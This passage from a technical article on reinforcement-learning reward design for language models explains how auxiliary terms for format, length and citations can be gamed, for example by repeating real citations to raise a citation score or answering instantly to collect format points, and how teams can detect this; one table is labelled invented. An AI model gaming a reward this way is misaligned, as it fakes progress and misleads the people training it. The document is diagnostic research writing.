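Another option is to switch the penalty off until the model is accurate enough. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the length penalty is zero until the group's accuracy passes a threshold, and then grows with accuracy. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Su and Cardie that continuously adjusts the penalty according to the model's accuracy.

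All of these designs depend on counting correct answers. If a designer replaced the solve rate in Ge and colleagues' formula with the average total reward, and correct formatting earned 0.2, a group of eight well-formatted wrong answers would have a "solve rate" of 0.2. The length penalty would apply again, and GRPO would again favour the shortest wrong answer.

### Switching terms off with a held-out score

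Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use a held-out score to decide how long each auxiliary term stays in the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal cases with six auxiliary terms, including ones for tags, citation format, writing style and whether the cited statutes exist. Rewards for the legal tasks themselves stay on throughout, and the method adds one auxiliary term at a time:

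1. At regular intervals, test the model on a development set, a collection of cases kept out of training.
2. If the best score so far has improved by less than a small amount over the last few tests (four in their example), remove the current term.
3. Restore the model, including the state of the optimiser, to its best checkpoint from that term's period.
4. Add the next term. After the last one, continue with the task rewards alone.

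A term's own reward does not affect these decisions. To show why, Hu and colleagues trained with only the term for real statutes, which measures the share of citations that refer to an actual law. A response with two real citations and two invented ones scores 0.50. If the model repeats the real citations until there are ten of them, the score rises to 10/12, or 0.83, though the response still contains two invented ones.

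| Training | Citation reward | Score for applying the law | Citations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| worked examples only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| then GRPO with the term always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| then GRPO with the term removed by the rule | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

With the citation reward always on, the model learned this trick, and its score for applying the law hardly changed. A system that adjusted training based on the citation reward would have registered excellent progress.

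The benefit over the whole benchmark was small. The model scored 0.7667 before reinforcement learning, 0.7684 after training on the task rewards alone, and 0.7671 with all six auxiliary terms on throughout. Removing terms by the rule raised the score to 0.7718, and restoring checkpoints as well raised it to 0.7786. In a separate test that started from an earlier model, changing only the order of the six terms moved the score by up to 0.0064, so chance could explain much of the differences.

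The rule also doesn't show what caused an improvement. The model keeps learning from the task rewards while a term is on, so the target metric can rise even if the term doesn't help. A useful term can also be removed because progress stalled for some other reason. Part of the gain may come from keeping good checkpoints, which a team could do without any auxiliary terms. The method needs more compute, since it runs extra tests and discards the training done after a checkpoint whenever it restores that checkpoint.

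### Weights that follow other measurements

Many designs change the weights gradually, using different measurements.

| Design | What sets the weights |
|---|---|
| *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* | a timetable |
| *From Trainee to Trainer* | share of short responses |
| *JudgePanel* | each term's distance from its own target |
| *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* | remaining error in each kind of intermediate claim |

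*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* follows a timetable that lowers the maximum reward for format while raising the maximum for correct tool calls from 2 to 3. The timetable doesn't depend on any measurement, so better formatting can't alter it by being mistaken for better skill. It also doesn't adjust if the model learns the format sooner or later than planned.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, trained a model to plan paths for several agents on a grid. Accuracy and length each start with a weight of 0.5. As the share of responses under about 1,500 tokens rises from 50% to 90%, the weights move to 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for length. The schedule deliberately gives length, the easier term, its largest weight early in training. On a problem that needs a long solution, the starting weights give a perfect answer of 4,096 tokens a reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same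 as a short invalid one. If most problems were like this, the share of short responses, and with it the weight on accuracy, would rise only if the model gave up on solving them.

Chen and colleagues did use the target metric to choose training tasks. After each round, the model analyzed its results on a fixed validation set, including the kinds of mistakes it had made, and chose the map sizes and obstacles for the next round. Although it had trained only on grids with two agents, it found valid paths 51.7% of the time on grids with three, compared with 40.4% when training used a random mixture of maps.

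Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, let every term affect the weights. Their 14-billion-parameter model compares two responses and picks the better one after writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. It earns separate rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. Each term $k$ has a target $\rho_k$, and its weight moves towards

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,\big(1 + \alpha\,(\rho_k - \bar{R}_k)\big),$$

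where $\bar{R}_k$ is the term's current average reward. A term below its target gains weight and a term above it loses some, within fixed limits. The factor $\alpha$ is larger for terms below their targets, so weights rise faster than they fall.

This can go wrong when an auxiliary term lags. If verdicts have reached their target but discussion quality remains below its own, the weight shifts to discussion, whether or not better discussions improve the verdicts. Setting an auxiliary target too high would have the same effect.

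In the published experiments, by contrast, weight moved away from format, the easy term, because it reached its ceiling after about 50 steps while the verdict reward was still improving. With GDPO, replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on one benchmark and from 85.0% to 87.5% on another. With ordinary GRPO, the gains were 2.5 and 1.7 points.

These results are good evidence that rebalancing the reward weights can help, but they don't show that every term should influence the rebalancing. The discussion and efficiency rewards already depend partly on a correct verdict, so improvement in them indicates skill better than improvement in the format reward would. Qian and colleagues also didn't test weights that respond only to verdict accuracy.

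In their chess experiments, Kim and colleagues adapted only the weights of the process terms. Claims with more remaining error get more weight, but the claim weights always sum to one, and the reward for choosing the best move has a fixed weight. The adaptation can therefore waste weight on a claim that the model can't improve, but only by taking it from other claims, not from accuracy.

### Learning the added reward itself

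In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed a more general version of this idea, in which an added reward is judged only by how well an agent trained on it performs by the original reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, their framework allows the added reward to change which policy is best. An agent with limited data or memory may never find the best policy for the original task, so training it on a reward that changes the goal can still raise its score on that task.

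The first method searched exhaustively through possible rewards, which is impractical for large problems. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, instead train a second network, with parameters $\eta$, to produce the added reward. Each round has two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{sum}}(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \alpha'\,\nabla_\eta J_{\text{task}}(\theta').$$

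The policy, with parameters $\theta$, learns from the weighted sum of the two rewards, while the reward network learns only from the task reward. The reward network's update computes how a small change in the added reward would have changed the policy, and whether the changed policy would have scored higher on the task. If rewarding a move makes the policy choose it more often and this raises the game score, the update increases the added reward for that move. It does not increase added rewards that change behaviour without affecting the score.

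Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on simulated robots. It beat training on the task reward alone in most cases but not all. For the games, they tried 24 combinations of settings for their method and plotted the best results, so the comparison with a baseline on standard settings favours their method. If no episode earns any task reward, the estimated gradient for $\eta$ is zero, so the reward network can't learn which behaviour to reward. GRPO with an outcome reward has the same limitation.

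### Where the target metric is a poor guide

The strongest objection to steering by the target metric alone is that it gives no information about problems the model never solves. In Koyluoglu's collection, the untrained model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems. A curriculum can leave such problems out, but it can't help the model learn from them.

An accuracy filter can also leave too few usable groups. In Yu's second test, the trainer generated 96 groups of five attempts per round, needed 32 mixed groups (those with both correct and incorrect attempts), and allowed at most ten rounds. If the model solved each problem 1% of the time, about 4.7 of the 96 groups would be mixed, and filling the batch would take about seven rounds. At a solve rate of 0.1%, it would take about 67 rounds, well over the limit.

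Discarding groups in which every answer is wrong also discards any useful training signal from their auxiliary terms. A search agent that can't yet write a valid query may need the format reward most in those groups, unless it has already learned the format from worked examples. Filtering by total reward would keep the format signal, but also the length penalty that ruined Yu's models.

Problems that the model fails today may become useful later in training. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of questions went from giving no signal to giving one during training. A system that permanently removes a task after a few failures would lose such problems, so Koyluoglu's curriculum never removes a bin.

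A second difficulty is that solve rates measured from small samples are noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, the solve rate measured from eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend many attempts per problem. Repeated measurements may come too late to help, since the average problem in Koyluoglu's runs came up at most 0.21 times in 250 steps. Grouping similar problems into bins lets each attempt improve the estimate for the whole bin.

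Errors in checking answers add more noise. Yu randomly reversed 5% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in one run and 15% in another. Many all-wrong groups then appeared to contain a correct answer, and the share of groups that passed the filter at the end of training rose from 22% without noise to 50% and 69%. Accuracy, corrected for the false verdicts, still ended at 0.745 and 0.756, about the same as without noise. These were single runs, and random errors are easier to withstand than systematic ones. For example, if the answer extractor misses unboxed answers, learning to box answers raises the measured solve rate, and a gain in format again steers training.

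A held-out score also becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to make a choice. On a development set of 500 questions, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. If a team keeps the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints, its score will be nearly 4 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. Checkpoints from one run tend to miss the same questions, so the real bias is smaller, but a rule that removes reward terms or restores checkpoints can still act on chance differences in score. Hu and colleagues report their results on separate test sets, so this bias does not inflate their final scores, but it still affects the choices made during training.

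## Telling a gain in a term from a gain in skill

A higher held-out score doesn't show whether the answers improved or only their format did, nor which reward term caused the gain. Several tests can help separate these possibilities, and some need no training.

### Before training

A team can start by writing down the easiest way to earn each term, as Li and Shi did before their theorem-proving runs. For a format reward, the easiest way is often to do less. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model answers questions about long videos by taking actions to examine them more closely. An early version had a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, and the model soon stopped taking actions. An immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format points, while each action risked a format error and a reward of zero. Comparing these two options before training would have predicted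 this. The researchers dropped the format reward because a malformed action already ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward.

Such predictions can be wrong, and the code may not match the formula on paper, so the next test is to alter some outputs by hand and score them with the real reward code. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *A-RSI* for a model that answers questions about charts, tables and diagrams. Their reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting it in a box, and subtracts 0.3 if the response doesn't finish normally with a boxed answer. They wrote seven responses to each of 1,000 training tasks and scored all 7,000.

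On every task, a correct, properly finished response outscored a wrong one. But formatting also raised the reward in 1,000 of 1,000 cases when correctness and stopping stayed the same, and so did finishing normally when correctness and format stayed the same. Wrong answers gained too. By the formula, a wrong answer scores −0.3 if the response reaches the length limit without a box, −0.2 if it reaches the limit after writing one, and +0.1 if it finishes with one. The auxiliary terms can shift a reward by at most 0.4, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one unless the checker makes a mistake. But when every response in a group is wrong, GRPO still reinforces those that score highest on format and stopping.

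The formula already implies these results, so the test mainly confirms that the code follows it. A harsher version found a bug. Liu and colleagues wrote 18 responses per task, including some that named the correct option and then hedged. The right verdict was clear in advance for 16 of the 18, which gave 16,000 verdicts across all tasks. The checker got 220 of them wrong, all on multiple-choice questions. A stricter checker fixed all 220, but it changed only one score when the researchers applied it to 16,000 responses from training. Altered outputs can therefore show what a reward permits, but finding out whether the model takes advantage of it requires the model's real outputs.

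For an agent that changes data in other software, the team has to alter a whole run. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examines the checkers of two agent benchmarks this way. The procedure takes a run that does the task correctly, adds an unwanted change, confirms that the change took effect, and then calls the checker. A checker that passes the altered run has a loophole. A repaired checker must fail the altered run and still pass the original, because a checker that rejected every run would also fail the altered one.

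Lyu recommends reporting how often the extractor finds any answer in the base model's outputs, which can be measured before training. If it often finds none, much of a later gain may come from better formatting.

### During training

The total reward is the least informative curve to watch. A more useful log records each term separately, before weighting and normalisation, and splits the results by task difficulty, using groups fixed before training. It also includes a held-out score that the reward never uses.

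The log should also count all-wrong groups and groups where only the auxiliary terms differ. At one stage of the *A-RSI* training, 196 tasks had groups with non-zero advantages, but only 166 of them had both right and wrong answers. On the other 30 tasks, the model was learning only about format and stopping. After another 200 updates, the counts were 163 and 155.

This difference changed which tasks the system trained on. The system replaces its tasks when the first count falls to 85% of its earlier value, and that count had fallen to 83%. The count based on correctness had fallen only to 93%, so the system would have kept the old tasks if it had used that count instead.

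It also helps to measure accuracy both strictly, counting only correct answers in the trained format, and leniently, ignoring format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures, along with the share of outputs in the trained format. A short run on maths problems raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share in the right format from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less.

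A total reward that rises mostly through auxiliary terms is a warning sign when correctness on hard tasks stalls or falls and all-wrong groups become more common. A falling held-out score, as with the search agent that had five rewards, is further evidence that the target skill isn't improving. When reward rises and evaluation falls, Verma advises checking the reward components first and then auditing the agent's behaviour.

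Parts of this pattern can have innocent explanations:

- **The skill may come later.** When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A team that had stopped at the plateau would have seen little but a change of format.
- **A cost term may be working as intended.** If answers get shorter and accuracy holds steady, the total should rise.
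- **The mix of tasks may have changed.** Singh and colleagues tested a method that picks problems the model is likely to solve about half the time. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy during training was 58%, compared with 71% for ordinary training, yet held-out accuracy was nearly the same. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the method raised training accuracy by about 8 points and held-out accuracy by only 1.7.
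- **The held-out test may be too small.** Verma found that a ranking based on 36 questions changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error with 36 questions is about 8 points.

If the correctness term rises on the training tasks while held-out accuracy stays flat, the model may be memorising those tasks. Changing the auxiliary terms wouldn't fix that.

### After training

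#### A run rewarded for format alone

The most direct control is to train the same model on the same data with only the format reward. In experiments by Shao's group, this achieved nearly half the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Without this control, a reader might have credited the whole gain to the correctness reward. Lyu cites a different study, which trained on a single example and recovered most of the gain with a format reward.

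*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses this control to test a method that rewards a model for confidence in its own answers. The method generally beat the format-only run across benchmarks and model sizes, but sometimes matched it or did slightly worse. According to the paper, learning the format may be all a model needs for a near-perfect score on a very easy benchmark.

If the full reward does no better than the format reward, the team has no evidence that its other terms helped. If it does better, format alone can't explain the difference. But a gain in the format-only run may involve more than formatting. Shao's model also switched to writing code, which changed its answers.

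Du and colleagues produced a similar effect without training by boosting, in the untrained model, internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. These were mostly features for operators, step breaks and LaTeX delimiters. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, about the same as after the short training run, and lenient accuracy again changed only modestly.

#### Removing one term at a time

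Retraining without one term measures what that term adds to the others. This takes a full training run per term, and the results can be misleading. If two terms encourage the same behaviour, removing either one may change nothing, so both look useless. If each term is normalised separately, removing one also gives the rest a larger share of the update.

Removing a reward term can also change the training data. Liu and colleagues plan to copy their model partway through training and continue training the copy without their stopping penalty. Their system drops groups in which all rewards are equal, and without the penalty it will drop more of them. They therefore note that the test will measure the combined effect of changing both the reward and the data.

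#### Scoring the same outputs again

Rescoring with a second answer extractor takes almost no extra work, because it uses stored outputs. For Lyu's 7-billion-parameter models, it indicated that most of the reported gain came from format. Liu and colleagues scored two models' answers to 1,000 benchmark questions, first with the original matching and then with a version that also accepts unboxed answers. MiMo-VL's gain shrank from 13.9 points to 1.3, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 5.1 to 4.7.

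Qwen3-VL's 4.7-point gain was not clearly a gain in reasoning. Questions where its response finished normally both before and after training lowered the total by 1.2 points, while the remaining questions, where at least one response hadn't finished, raised it by 5.9. The model had largely learned to finish in time. That is useful, but a longer token limit can provide some of the same benefit. Another model in the study, MM-Zero, led its base model by 4.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but by only 2.5 points with twice that limit. The split between finished and unfinished responses is only descriptive, because training itself changes which responses finish.

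A change of format during training can also make a model seem to lose a skill. In most of their runs, Singh and colleagues used a checker that reads the boxed answer or, if there is no box, the last number in the response, so the reward did not require a box. Late in one of these runs, a 4-billion-parameter model stopped using one. Its final accuracy was 0.814 under this checker and 0.004 under a strict checker that reads only boxes.

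Less extreme cases were fairly common. In one study, the two checkers' scores differed by more than 10 points in 49 of 408 evaluations. When the researchers retrained the affected setups with the strict checker as the reward, the gap never exceeded 10 points in 2,196 evaluations, and accuracy under the default checker was no lower. For software that reads only the box, 0.004 is the relevant score, so a team should report both checkers' scores.

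#### Repeating the run

Chance can produce a gain that looks real. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the problem-picking method first gained 1.0 point over six seeds, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.9. Over eighteen new seeds, Singh and colleagues found a difference of −0.04 points. Liu and colleagues trained each version of their system once, so they give little weight to small differences between versions.

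Repetition guards against luck but not against a biased measurement, such as an extractor that misses unboxed answers with every seed.

### Reading a set of scores

In this invented example, a team trains a model that earns 1 point for a correct answer that the extractor can find in a box, earns 0.3 for the required format, and loses up to 0.2 for length. The team also trains a copy on the format reward alone. The held-out test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions.

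| Invented figures | Before training | Full reward | Format reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness term | 0.26 | 0.42 | – |
| format term | 0.18 | 0.29 | – |
| length charge | −0.12 | −0.05 | – |
| total reward | 0.32 | 0.66 | – |
| held-out accuracy, boxed answers only | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| held-out accuracy, second extractor | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| easy questions, second extractor | 70% | 76% | 70% |
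| hard questions, second extractor | 14% | 8% | 14% |

The total reward has doubled, and nearly half of the rise comes from the correctness term. Held-out accuracy on boxed answers has also risen by 16 points. If the team had only these figures, it would probably announce a gain in skill.

The format-only copy also gained 16 points, and the second extractor shows no overall change. The model used to box about 60% of its correct answers and now boxes about 98%. The correctness term rose because it also counts only boxed answers.

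The split by difficulty shows a real change. Accuracy on hard questions fell from 14% to 8%, about three standard errors, while accuracy on easy questions rose by about two. The format-only copy lost no accuracy on hard questions, so the length penalty is the most likely cause of the drop. The team should next train without that penalty, over several seeds. If accuracy on hard questions stays near 14%, the penalty probably caused the drop. If it still falls to about 8%, the team should check whether most hard groups contain no correct answer, which would leave the model learning mainly from easy problems.
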